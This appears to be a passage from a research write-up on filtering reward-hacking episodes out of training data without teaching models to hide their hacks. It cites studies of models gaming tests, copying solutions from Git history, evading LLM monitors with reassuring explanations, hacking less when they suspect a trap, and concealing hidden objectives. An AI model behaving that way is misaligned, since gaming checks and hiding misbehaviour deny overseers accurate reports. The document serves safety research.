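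The developer should test both adding admissions to silent hacks and cutting them from disclosed ones. An added admission may read oddly, and a judge could react to that. Cutting one avoids this problem but can leave a gap. The developer should try admissions in the reasoning, the closing message and the code comments, because the filter may not read all of them, and should include euphemisms as well as plain confessions.

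Suppose a filter keeps 160 of 200 silent hacks, but only 120 of the same 200 after an admission is added to each. The survival ratio *k* of disclosed to silent hacks is then 120/160, or 0.75. If the data start with four disclosed hacks for every silent one, filtering leaves three for every silent one, and the disclosure rate falls from 80% to 75%.

LLM judges are not fully consistent, so some decisions will flip the other way. In this example, 46 hacks might go from kept to deleted and 6 from deleted to kept. McNemar's test compares those two counts and ignores episodes whose decision stayed the same. Here it gives a p-value below 0.0001. The *evalci* software library (Chandrahas, 2026) switches to an exact version of the test when fewer than 25 pairs disagree.

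The developer also needs a control edit, such as rewording a sentence that has nothing to do with the hack, to measure how often an irrelevant change alters the decision. In OpenAI's investigation of its accidental grading, graders that saw the chain of thought disagreed with graders that didn't about as often as two blind graders with slightly different prompts disagreed with each other. Redwood Research pointed out that rewording the prompt might change 3% of grades, in which case the comparison couldn't rule out an effect of 1%. Even if none of 300 edits changes the decision, the true flip rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

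The edit test is still needed when the judge has been told to ignore the model's words. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) told their judge to look at what the response did and not to trust comments, explanations or justifications, then used it to penalise hacks during RL on programming problems. Blocks of explanation after the code appeared in 29% of hacks, compared with 5% in runs without the judge, and printouts of labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Hacks with these features were slightly more likely to get past the judge. A third version of each episode, with a reassuring note in place of the admission, would show whether a filter has the same weakness.

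The edit test holds the actions fixed, so it can't show whether agents that disclose their hacks also hack more blatantly. If they do, even a filter that ignores admissions will delete more disclosed hacks than undisclosed ones.

### Auditing the disclosure rate

The next step is to estimate the disclosure rate before and after filtering, using hacks that the developer can identify without relying on the model's statements. The simplest way is to draw one random sample from the unfiltered data, label it, and run the filter on it. Say the sample contains 80 disclosed hacks and 20 undisclosed ones, and the filter deletes 60 of the disclosed hacks and 4 of the undisclosed ones. That leaves 20 disclosed and 16 undisclosed hacks, so the disclosure rate has fallen from 80% to 56%. An audit of only the deleted episodes would miss the 16 undisclosed hacks that remain in the data.

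Hidden tests are the easiest way to find the hacks, but they miss some. *EvilGenie* (2025), a reward hacking benchmark, found that incorrect solutions can pass every test, including the hidden ones.

Planted opportunities to hack, such as the altered tests in *ImpossibleBench* (2025), make hacks easier to identify. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) hides the solution or the held-out tests in a folder and logs all reads and writes of those files. The log proves that the agent opened a file but not that it used the contents, so the developer has to decide whether opening the file counts as misbehaviour. For machine-learning tasks, *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants a shortcut that works on the public data but not the held-out data, and uses the gap between the two scores to detect agents that took it.

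A human audit of random episodes is slow, but it can find hacks that nobody thought to plant or test for. Finding rare hacks requires a large sample. A hack that occurs in 8% of episodes will almost certainly appear in a sample of 100, while one that occurs in 0.01% has about a 1% chance of appearing.

Someone then has to decide which hacks the model disclosed. Barak and colleagues sorted confessions into five categories, which need only small changes to fit ordinary episodes. The model can admit that the bad behaviour made it fail an objective, mention the behaviour elsewhere without admitting the failure, say it is unsure, not mention the behaviour, or deny it. Before looking at the results, the developer should decide which categories count as disclosure. The developer should also report denials separately from silence.

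If an LLM does the sorting, its errors will bias the rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having humans label a sample to estimate the judge's *sensitivity*, here the share of real disclosures it recognises, and its *specificity*, the share of silent hacks it correctly calls silent. The standard correction is:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

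A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would measure a true disclosure rate of 80% as 73%, and the formula recovers the 80%.

The judge may be less accurate on the filtered data, though, because a filter that misses some disclosures tends to miss the euphemistic ones. Suppose the true rate after filtering is 75%, but the judge now detects only 70% of disclosures. The measured rate is then 54%, which the old correction adjusts to 57%. The developer would report a fall of 23 points when the real fall was 5. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that one calibration fits every model in a comparison. The developer therefore needs separate human-labelled samples from before and after filtering.

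The results should also be split by prompt difficulty, for instance by how often the original model solves each prompt honestly. Difficulty strongly affects hacking. When Wong and colleagues trained a model without a monitor on problems it initially solved 20% of the time, it learned to hack in every run. On an easier set, which it initially solved 49% of the time, it learned to hack in 60% of runs. If hacks are concentrated on hard prompts, the disclosure rate there could drop sharply while the average over all prompts hardly changes.

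### Retraining in four arms

The audit tests the claim about the data, but the claim about the model needs an experiment. The developer trains the same starting model on four versions of the dataset. For the running example of 10,000 episodes, the expected contents are:

| Training data | Episodes | Disclosed hacks | Silent hacks | Misbehaviour rate | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000 | 800 | 200 | 10% | 80% |
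| Disclosure-based filter | 9,200 | 0 | 200 | 2.2% | 0% |
| Random deletion | 9,200 | 736 | 184 | 10% | 80% |
| Independent detector | 9,200 | 160 | 40 | 2.2% | 80% |

In the last arm, the developer deletes 800 of the 1,000 known hacks at random, whether or not the model disclosed them. The other 200 stay because the two filters have to leave the same number of hacks, though in production it would make sense to delete all 1,000. If hacks differ in difficulty or type, the developer should also match the remaining hacks on those traits.

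Comparing the disclosure-based filter with no filter measures the filter's total effect. Comparing random deletion with no filter shows how much of that effect comes from having less data. The disclosure-based filter and random deletion leave datasets of equal size, so any difference between them must come from which episodes the filter deleted. That difference could still reflect either the missing hacks or the missing admissions.

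The disclosure-based arm and the independent-detector arm each have 9,200 episodes and 200 hacks, and differ only in whether the model disclosed those hacks. If the model trained on the disclosure-based arm discloses a smaller share of its hacks than the other model does, the filter has selected against disclosure in the model as well as in the data. The developer should also compare how often each model hacks without disclosing it, because that is the most important harm.

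The random arm can rule out the possibility that a filter's effect comes only from shrinking the dataset. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), retraining without examples flagged as mislabelled raised accuracy by 11.6 points on average. Deleting the same number at random changed it by between −1.7 and +1.8 points, so the gain didn't come from the smaller dataset. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) uses the same control for emergent misalignment, without repeating the remaining examples to make up for those it removed. This still allows a fair comparison among the three smaller datasets, but the unfiltered arm will get more training steps unless the developer fixes the number of steps.

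All four models should then attempt new tasks while an independent detector counts the hacks. Short questions about behaviour are a poor substitute. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, removed suspect examples from a conversation dataset and usually got better results on multiple-choice questions, but found little advantage in an open-ended audit. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released datasets and code that could also be used to measure how well a monitor can read the model's reasoning. This measurement may miss the loss of rare admissions, so it can't replace counting them directly.

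The developer should test several checkpoints and, if possible, the model after its next stage of RL, because a single evaluation after fine-tuning can miss misbehaviour that appears later. In the toy model, silent misbehaviour fell early in training and rose later, and the students in *Countdown-Code* began hacking only in the RL stage after fine-tuning.

All other training settings must be the same in every arm, because a difference in one of them could look like an effect of the filter. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom found that a model trained with a KL divergence penalty learned to hack with reasoning that didn't match its output, while a model trained without the penalty hacked with faithful reasoning. With only two runs, this difference may be due to chance.

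Each arm also needs several training runs with different random seeds. With three runs per arm, a two-sided rank test can't give a p-value below 0.1, even if every run in one arm beats every run in the other. With five, it can reach 0.008. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) resumed five runs per arm from a shared checkpoint at step 1,000 and trained them to step 1,254. This takes much less compute than full retraining, but it understates the variation between runs because they share most of their history.

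### How many episodes the comparison needs

Suppose the developer wants to detect a fall in the disclosure rate from 80% to 70%. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with average *p̄*, the number of misbehaving episodes needed in each arm is:

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

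The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.8 and 0.7, *n* is about 293. These must be episodes in which the model misbehaved, because other episodes carry no information about *d*. If 2% of episodes contain misbehaviour, the developer needs about 14,650 episodes per arm, or 58,600 for all four.

A filter that reduces hacking also makes its effect on disclosure harder to measure. Collecting 293 hacks takes 2,930 episodes if the model hacks in 10% of them, but about 13,300 if it hacks in 2.2%. Smaller effects also take more episodes to detect. Detecting a fall in the disclosure rate from 80% to 75% takes about 1,094 hacks per arm, or 54,700 episodes per arm if the model hacks in 2% of them.

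The formula assumes independent episodes and perfect labels. Attempts at the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of attempts at different prompts. Chandrahas cites earlier work in which accounting for this more than tripled the standard errors. If the standard error triples, the developer needs nine times as many episodes for the same precision, so using many prompts with few attempts each is better. Labelling errors also shrink the measured difference. With the judge described above, a fall from 80% to 70% is measured as a fall from 73% to 64.5%, which takes about 466 hacks per arm to detect.

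Testing with planted tasks takes far fewer episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of episodes on the tasks that Ozer and Nti built, so about 340 episodes would supply the 293 hacks. However, the model may not disclose planted hacks as often as natural ones.

### Misreading the results

Planted tasks can mislead because the model may recognise them. OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests. In *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers told models to maximise their test scores and, in some runs, also told them that the monitor was down. Before any further training, the models never hacked in the scored responses where their reasoning showed that they suspected a trap.

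Planted hacks may also differ in kind from natural ones. *EvilGenie* notes that many of the hacks reported in *ImpossibleBench* consist of correcting a wrong test. An agent has little reason to hide such a correction, so the disclosure rate on these tasks could be higher than on ordinary work. The developer can check by comparing the disclosure rate on planted hacks with the rate on natural hacks from the random audit. If the rates clearly differ, or the agent's reasoning mentions a test or a trap, the planted result doesn't carry over to ordinary work.

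Flagged text can become rarer while the hacking continues, as it did in OpenAI's penalty experiment, so falling flag counts are easy to mistake for improvement. When this happens, flags fall much faster than the hacks found by hidden tests or action logs.

A second LLM judge may not reveal the problem. In three of the runs by Wong and colleagues, the accuracy of the judge used in training dropped by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in those runs dropped by between 30% and 34%.

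A change in the mix of hacks can lower the overall disclosure rate even if the model discloses each kind of hack as often as before. Suppose a model hacks 500 times on easy prompts and 500 times on hard ones, and discloses 90% of the easy hacks and 60% of the hard ones. The overall rate is 75%. If retraining removes 400 of the easy hacks and changes nothing else, the overall rate falls to 65%. A tester can tell that the mix caused the drop because the rate within each group is unchanged, and weighting those rates by the original mix gives 75% again.

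*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) may describe a similar case. The researchers trained models to follow a written set of principles and then rewarded them for hacking. On one of two coding benchmarks, all three monitors caught a smaller share of these models' hacks than of the original model's. The researchers think the trained models were hacking on tasks where hacks are harder to catch. Comparing only the tasks that every model hacked would test that explanation, and a developer can compare disclosure rates the same way.

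A model may fail to disclose a hack because it misread the specification and treated a wrong solution, such as returning a constant, as correct. Barak and colleagues found that missed confessions were more common after confusion than after intentional misbehaviour. The action log is the best evidence for telling the two apart, because a filtered model may have stopped putting signs of intent in what it writes. If the agent opened the test file and then copied the expected values into its code, confusion is unlikely to explain the missing disclosure. If it never saw the tests and its reasoning treats the constant as correct, the episode should be counted separately.

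## Filters that treat disclosed and silent misbehaviour alike

If a filter fails these tests, the developer can redesign it so that an admission no longer determines which episodes stay in the training data. One option is to hide the model's statements from the filter and judge only what the model did. Another is to drop whole prompts, using one set of samples to choose which to drop and a new set for training. A third is to use admissions to find and close the loopholes in a task, then sample all its episodes again. Each design has drawbacks and can still select against disclosure in some circumstances.

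### Hiding the model's statements

A *blinded filter* judges an episode without seeing what the model wrote about its own conduct. The developer copies every episode and removes the reasoning, closing message, any confession and code comments from the copy. An independent detector examines the remaining actions and files and the results of hidden tests. The developer deletes the episodes the detector flags and trains on the complete originals of the rest.

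Suppose the detector finds 60% of both the disclosed and the silent hacks in the 10,000-episode example. The filter then removes 480 of the 800 disclosed hacks and 120 of the 200 silent ones, leaving 400 hacks among 9,400 episodes. The misbehaviour rate is now 4.3%, and the disclosure rate is still 80%. Silent hacks fall from 2.0% of the data to 0.9%. In the toy model of training, the expected reward becomes −0.6*m*, which doesn't depend on the disclosure rate, so the first training step puts no pressure on disclosure.

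Hiding admissions from the filter doesn't guarantee equal recall on disclosed and silent hacks. A model that admits its hacks may also hack more crudely, which makes those hacks easier to detect. Suppose a dataset contains 800 disclosed hacks and 200 silent ones. If the filter catches 90% of the disclosed hacks and 30% of the silent ones, 80 disclosed and 140 silent hacks remain, and the disclosure rate drops from 80% to 36%.

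The outcome depends on what the detector misses:

disclosed-to-silent ratio after filtering = ratio before × (1 − recall on disclosed) / (1 − recall on silent)

A small gap in recall can therefore matter even with an excellent detector. If the detector catches 99% of disclosed hacks and 95% of silent ones, the disclosure rate among the remaining hacks falls to 44%. But only 18 of the 1,000 hacks remain, so the drop is much less worrying.

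Recall can also be unequal because the tasks differ. Khursheed and colleagues suspected this in the experiment described in the previous section, where monitors caught a smaller share of the trained models' hacks. When they compared only the 70 tasks that every model hacked, each monitor caught the trained models' hacks about as often as the original model's, whether or not it could see the reasoning. A developer who finds unequal recall should also compare disclosed and silent hacks on the same tasks. If the gap disappears, hiding more text from the detector won't help, and the detector needs to improve on the tasks where hacks are hard to see.

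### Less misbehaviour or less silent misbehaviour

Even with a blinded filter, a developer could also delete every admission. The table compares the options and gives the detector's recall on disclosed and silent hacks in brackets.

| Filter | Episodes left | Disclosed hacks | Silent hacks | Misbehaviour rate | Silent hacks as share of data | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 800 | 200 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 80% |
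| Disclosure-based | 9,200 | 0 | 200 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Blinded (60%, 60%) | 9,400 | 320 | 80 | 4.3% | 0.9% | 80% |
| Blinded (90%, 30%) | 9,220 | 80 | 140 | 2.4% | 1.5% | 36% |
| Blinded (60%, 60%), then all admissions deleted | 9,080 | 0 | 80 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0% |

The disclosure-based filter leaves about half as much misbehaviour as the blinded filter with 60% recall, but more than twice as much silent misbehaviour. Using both leaves the least misbehaviour, 0.9%, all of it silent. Adding the disclosure-based filter to the blinded one removes another 320 known hacks, but the same 80 silent hacks remain. The developer therefore has to choose between removing those 320 hacks and keeping data in which the model admits most of its misbehaviour.

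On these tasks the combination looks better. A model that copied either dataset exactly would hack silently in about 0.9% of episodes, but with the blinded filter alone it would also commit disclosed hacks in another 3.4%. The reason to keep the 320 is that they may make the model more likely to disclose hacks later, in situations the detector never covered. Suppose a loophole in a later RL stage raises the misbehaviour rate to 50%. A model that still discloses 80% of its hacks would hack silently in 10% of episodes, compared with 50% for a model that discloses none. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the disclosure rate in fine-tuning data carries over to such a stage, so the size of this benefit is a guess.

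If a developer keeps episodes with admissions, the amount of hacking left in the training data depends on the detector. At 95% recall on both disclosed and silent hacks, only 40 disclosed hacks and 10 silent ones remain, and the misbehaviour rate is about 0.6% without any further deletion. At 20% recall, 640 disclosed hacks remain, and keeping them to encourage candour would also teach a lot of hacking. A developer with a weak detector will probably want to delete the disclosed hacks or alter them before training.

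### Detectors and graders in practice

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, built a detector that relies mainly on running code. For each task, a language model writes a script that calls the changed code on several inputs and marks which of them the task description covers. The detector runs the script on both the task's reference solution and the agent's patch, and records a possible fault if their results differ on a covered input. Nothing the agent wrote about its patch can affect this comparison.

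Rajan ran this check on 873 patches from the data used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. All of them had passed the tests, but 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference on a case that the task described. A language model then reviewed these differences and could dismiss them but not add new ones. It classified 60 patches (6.9%) as wrong fixes. One detected the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a table. The checks cost $45.88 in API fees, about five cents per patch.

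This design is close to blinded, but the reviewer sees the patch and can read an admission in a code comment. The comment can't create a flag, but it might stop the reviewer from dismissing one. Removing comments before the review would prevent this.

The method needs a reference solution, which many tasks lack. It also detects wrong code whether the agent cheated or made an honest mistake. On some input, 60.7% of the patches differed from the reference, but most of these weren't wrong fixes. The verdicts also depend on the reviewer. When Rajan repeated the review with a different model, that model confirmed 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and added 32 others, and no human labelled any of them. Rajan's figures don't separate admitted faults from silent ones, so they can't show whether recall is equal for the two.

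Some misbehaviour consists entirely of statements, such as a report that describes tests the agent never ran. A filter without access to the report can't detect this. The developer can instead compare the report's claims with the action log and delete the episode only if a claim is false, not because the report admits misbehaviour.

OpenAI recommends part of the blinded design for RL in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, which sets out early guidelines for training its most capable models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitoring of it. The guidelines also call for graders that penalise attempts to hack the test environment, so these graders have to rely on evidence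 other than the reasoning.

OpenAI's automated investigators examine tool actions and available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access and similar behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) expresses the hope that the reasoning still contains information that training has discouraged the outputs from showing, such as an intent to misbehave. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats a model that states its intention to cheat as easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. During training and before deployment, OpenAI evaluates how easily its models can be monitored in this sense.

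Keeping graders and monitors apart protects disclosure only if the monitors' findings don't decide what the next model trains on. If a developer deletes every transcript whose reasoning triggered an alert, it is again filtering on disclosure. The Indian Express also mentions agents and human reviewers that clean training datasets, and in its account the rule about reasoning applies only to graders. Under that rule, graders can still see admissions in final answers and code comments. A developer also has to test that graders can't see the reasoning, because the accidents that Redwood Research reviewed happened despite OpenAI's policy against grading it.

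### Dropping whole prompts

Hacks often cluster on particular prompts, so a developer might drop every prompt on which the filter flags any sample. This also removes the silent hacks on those prompts, which deleting single episodes would leave in. But every hack in the remaining data is still silent, because a prompt is kept only if none of its samples contains a disclosure.

For example, suppose the 10,000 episodes consist of ten samples from each of 1,000 prompts. *m* is 2% on 900 easy prompts and 82% on 100 hard ones, and *d* is 80% on both. This again gives 1,000 hacks, of which 800 are disclosed. Dropping every prompt with a flag removes nearly all the hard prompts and about 134 easy ones. The remaining 7,660 or so episodes contain about 31 hacks, a misbehaviour rate of 0.4%, but none of those hacks are disclosed.

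The repair is to let one batch of samples decide which prompts to keep and to train on another:

1. Draw ten audit samples from each prompt and count those that contain a disclosure.
2. Drop the prompt if there are three or more.
3. Discard all the audit samples.
4. Draw ten new samples from each remaining prompt and keep them whether or not they contain a disclosure.

A sample contains a disclosure with probability *md*, which is 1.6% on an easy prompt and 65.6% on a hard one. The chance that at least three of ten samples contain one is about 0.05% for an easy prompt and 99.6% for a hard one. On average, the developer loses fewer than one of the 900 easy prompts and keeps fewer than one of the 100 hard ones. The new batch has about 9,000 episodes, including 183 hacks, a misbehaviour rate of 2.0%. Eighty percent of the hacks are disclosed, so silent hacks make up about 0.4% of the data.

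The new samples keep their disclosures because the developer made the decision about the prompt before generating them. The term kept(*y*) from the earlier derivation is now the same for every episode on a given prompt, so the filter adds no penalty for disclosing. For the same reason, training on all the new samples would not change the model on average. To teach it anything, the developer still needs some other selection, such as a correctness check, which must not depend on admissions either.

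Reusing the audit samples for training would do little harm in this example, because the two kinds of prompt are far apart. The harm is greater for prompts near the threshold. About a third of prompts with an *m* of 40% pass the audit, and they tend to be those whose samples happened to contain few disclosures. Training on the same samples would lower the disclosure rate on these prompts from 80% to 61%, while training on a new batch would leave it at 80%.

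The main drawback is that the developer loses nearly all the hard prompts, which may be the ones the model most needs to practise. Sampling also takes almost twice as much compute. If the hard prompts are hard because their tests are wrong, the developer loses little by dropping them, but can't tell from a count of disclosures whether a task is broken or just difficult.

These figures hold only if the audit detects every disclosure and never flags an honest episode. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, the two Claude models honestly reported a faulty test. If the audit classified such reports as admissions, it would drop the prompts on which the models had behaved best. Both batches must also come from the same model with the same settings, because a later version may hack on different prompts.

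The assumption most likely to fail is that *d* is the same on every prompt. Suppose the model discloses every hack on 80 of the hard prompts and none on the other 20. The overall disclosure rate is still 80%, but the audit now drops the 80 prompts and keeps the 20. The new batch of 9,200 episodes contains 344 hacks, of which the model disclosed only 42%. Separate samples prevent selection among the episodes of one prompt, but the filter can still select for prompts on which the model stays silent.

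An independent detector applied to the audit samples would avoid this, provided its recall doesn't depend on disclosure. The nearest published example is Rajan's score for coding tasks, which depends partly on how often an attacking model's exploits pass the tests. Of 50 tasks, 38 scored above 0.70 and stayed, 11 scored between 0.40 and 0.70 and needed repair, and one scored below 0.40 and dropped out. The exploits come from separate runs by the attacker, so no training episode affects the decision about its own task. Rajan used the score only to choose tasks for repair, which often makes more sense than discarding them.

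### Repairing the environment

An *environment* is everything the agent works with on a task, including its files, tools, tests and scoring rule. An admission often reveals which part of the environment made a hack possible. The developer can close the loophole and check the repair, instead of only deleting the episode. They can then replace every episode from the old environment, including the honest ones, with new samples from the repaired one.

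Replacing all the episodes is essential. If the developer replaces only the 800 disclosed hacks, and all the replacements are honest, the dataset still contains 200 silent hacks and no disclosed ones. Resampling every episode removes the silent hacks that used the same loophole, even if no one has identified them.

Admissions suit this purpose because the developer needs only one per loophole. If the model uses a loophole *n* times and discloses each use independently with probability *d*, the chance of at least one disclosure is:

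1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

If a model discloses only 20% of its hacks, a loophole it uses 20 times has a 99% chance of being disclosed at least once. A filter that deleted only the disclosed episodes would leave about 16 of those 20 hacks in the data.

Several projects have repaired environments after finding hacks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a paper on a Xiaomi model, comes closest to describing repair guided by disclosures. It prints agents' reasoning beside their actions. In one episode, the agent had to fix a bug in Sphinx, a documentation tool. It reasoned, "Let me look for the fix. The issue is likely fixed in later versions", and then searched for newer releases. The developers removed later commits and cached solutions from the coding environments and blocked access to published fixes. They then had a separate agent look for remaining exploits, repaired what it found, and reran it until it found none.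 The actions alone would have exposed most of the printed hacks, so it isn't clear how much the stated intentions helped.

During RL, the developers kept auditing episodes for new loopholes and set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of episodes, but this count excludes any hacks the audits missed. In *Maco-RL* (2026), the developers saw agents copy solutions from the Git history and leftover build files, so they removed those sources and protected the test files. Maintainers can also start from known exploits. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) gives them a list of 331 environments to fix, all confirmed hackable, from 1,860 tasks in five public benchmarks.

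*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs on a much larger scale. The researchers used RL to train teams of agents in 147 environments, and every one to three days they audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. By the end of the run, they had merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. They searched for suspicious commands, leaked answers and large groups of identical scores, and these checks work equally well whether or not a model discloses its misbehaviour. When the task was to build a WebAssembly interpreter, for example, 53 of 225 sessions ended on exactly the score that a program gets by printing "error" for every input.

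When one loophole was closed, agents often switched to another. After Zarov and colleagues removed the solutions from the Git history of one set of coding tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the repository or the original fix from GitHub. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. In another environment, an agent stored the expected outputs of a C compiler's test programs in a table. The table still worked after the environment renamed the variables in those programs, and the agent scored 1,247 points, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt. Zarov and colleagues concluded that a complete fix would require generating new test programs for every build.

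Repairs can also be wrong. Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, and 61.9% of the tests with a clear result also rejected the reference solution. In one run, a judge model considered 7 of 8 hackable tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan therefore accepts a repair only if the reference solution passes the new test and the wrong patch fails it. By this standard, 290 of the 324 wrong fixes eventually found in SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data have a working test. Even after the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2, a coding benchmark, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, Rajan found exploits for 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

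These projects repaired environments mainly for RL or benchmarks. In RL, later episodes automatically come from the repaired version. A developer building an SFT dataset has to deliberately discard the old episodes and pay to sample them all again. If the hacks cluster in a few environments, resampling only those costs less.

Fixing only the loopholes that the model admits to using can also favour silence, because the others stay open. Suppose the model uses two loopholes equally often, always discloses one and never discloses the other. Once the developer closes the disclosed one, all the remaining hacks are silent. Schulz warned of this effect when developers patch the problems a monitor finds. The pressure is weaker than with a filter, because closing a loophole stops both admitted and silent hacks through it, while a filter removes only the admitted ones. Independent audits like those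 of Zarov and colleagues reduce the pressure further by finding loopholes that the model never mentions.

A successful repair also leaves few hacks, so although the new data doesn't penalise disclosure, it contains few examples from which a model could learn to admit a hack. Zarov and colleagues trained a model that almost never took part in harmful actions in their safety tests, but in two of three scenarios it became less likely to report problems to humans as training went on. They suspect the decline happened because such reports weren't rewarded, though they didn't test this. The scenarios involved a takeover and a cyberattack, so they are only indirect evidence about whether models will admit ordinary hacks.

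## Keeping flagged episodes in altered form

A developer who finds a disclosed hack can alter the episode instead of deleting it or training on all of it, because only the admission is worth imitating. They can exclude the hack from the loss, rewrite the episode, or label it so that the model learns to treat it as a special case. Some versions of these methods still select against disclosure as strongly as deletion does.

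### Masking the misbehaviour

SFT adds up a loss over the tokens of an episode, and each token can have its own weight *w*:

loss = −Σ *w* · log *p*(token | earlier tokens)

Normally the weight is 1 for everything the model wrote and 0 for the task and the tool outputs. *Loss masking* also sets the weight to 0 for chosen parts of the model's own text. The model still reads those parts as context, but training doesn't make it more likely to write them. For a short version of the coding episode with stored answers, the weights would be:

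| Part of the episode | Text | Plain SFT | Deletion | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a function that passes these tests | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning | The tests use only three inputs, so I can return those values | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code | return {1: 1, 2: 4, 3: 9}[n] | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Test output | 3 passed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Closing message | The function returns stored values and will fail on other inputs | 1 | 0 | 1 |

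The log-probability of the episode is log *p*(hack) + log *p*(admission | hack), and masking the hack trains only the second term. The model learns what to write after a hack that is already in the transcript. The loss does not directly reward hacking, so in principle masking should not teach the model to misbehave and then report it.

In the toy model with one logit for the act and one for disclosure, masking pushes the act down by *d* · *m*(1 − *m*), exactly as deletion does. The push on disclosure is zero, because the 800 admissions and the 200 silent endings occur in the proportions the model already produces. A model that fitted the data exactly would end up as follows:

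| Treatment of disclosed hacks | Misbehaviour rate | Disclosure rate | Silent misbehaviour, share of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 10% | 80% | 2.0% |
| Deletion | 2.2% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Masking | 2.2% | 80% | 0.4% |

On these numbers masking is clearly better than deletion, and it needs no independent detector. But the result depends on three assumptions.

Masking the hack and training on the admission works only if the admission comes after the hack. An admission in the reasoning is usually a plan to hack, and training a model to write the plan makes it more likely to hack. The developer therefore has to mask the plan too, as in the table above. But hacks the model doesn't admit to stay in the data, and it is trained at full weight on their reasoning, which mentions no plan. Masking thus selects against admissions in the chain of thought much as deletion does.

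For masking to reduce silent misbehaviour, the model must also disclose some hacks of the same kinds that it sometimes leaves undisclosed. If the 800 disclosed hacks all used one trick and the 200 silent ones all used another, masking would suppress the first trick but not the second. Silent misbehaviour would then be 2.2%, as with deletion.

Finally, the toy model assumes that training on admissions has no side effects on behaviour. In a real network, the same weights produce both the hack and the report, so training on many admissions might also make the model more likely to misbehave.

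### Evidence from self-report training

An ablation by Li and colleagues comes closest to testing masking. They trained GPT-4.1 to report truthfully on its factual answers, half of which were wrong. OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets the user give each of the model's messages a weight of 0 or 1. In the main experiment, both the answer and the report had a weight of 1, so GPT-4.1 learned both to give wrong answers and to admit them.

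The researchers then gave the trained model a hidden objective, such as getting a user's email address, and told it to keep the objective secret. When they asked whether it had one, its answers identified the episodes with hidden objectives almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 for the untrained model. (F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of positive answers that are correct.) Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, and none from the untrained model. The trained model still carried out its hidden objectives about as often as before.

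When Li and colleagues set the weight of the first message to 0, most of the benefit disappeared. Follow-up questions recovered no details on any of the four tasks, and detection dropped sharply on two.

The likely reason is that the model had almost nothing left to learn from the masked version. Before any training, GPT-4.1 already judged its earlier answers correctly 99% of the time. Training it only to give wrong answers lowered that to 72%, where guessing would score 50%. Learning to give wrong answers therefore seems to have made the model less honest about them, which training on the admissions could then correct. Li and colleagues offer this as one explanation, and it fits another of their results, in which a system prompt ordering a false answer partly restored the benefit even though the first message still had no weight in training.

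The unmasked version can make a model answer far more questions wrongly. In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on factual questions that the original model could answer. A model trained on the original recipe got 43% of them wrong, and one trained on a close variant got 48% wrong. GPT-4.1 without the fine-tuning got 9% wrong when retested. Masking is meant to prevent this habit of misbehaving and then reporting it.

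Chaurasia and colleagues tried to avoid it by using the model's own mistakes. The *off-policy* version used wrong answers the model never gave, while the *on-policy* version used wrong answers it had produced itself, on questions it got right between 40% and 80% of the time. The on-policy model's error rate was only 11%, but its honesty transferred much less well than the off-policy model's. In one test, the prompt told the model to argue for a given answer and conceal any mistake. The researchers then asked the model whether the answer was true, and subtracted its confession rate for correct answers from its rate for wrong ones. The difference was 48 points for the off-policy model and 5 for the on-policy model, which was no better than without training.

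They could not explain the gap. Perhaps the on-policy model believed its own mistakes, so training never taught it to admit anything it knew to be wrong, but models trained on mistakes they rarely made did no better than models trained on mistakes they made most of the time. The results come from one model and mostly from a single random seed.

A group at Anthropic has shown that training only on the report can work. The group left the model's first answer out of the loss and trained the model to report truthfully on answers it had produced itself. The average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52% across five unfamiliar test settings, three of which used models explicitly trained to lie. Unlike in the ablation, the model's reports would often have been lies without this training.

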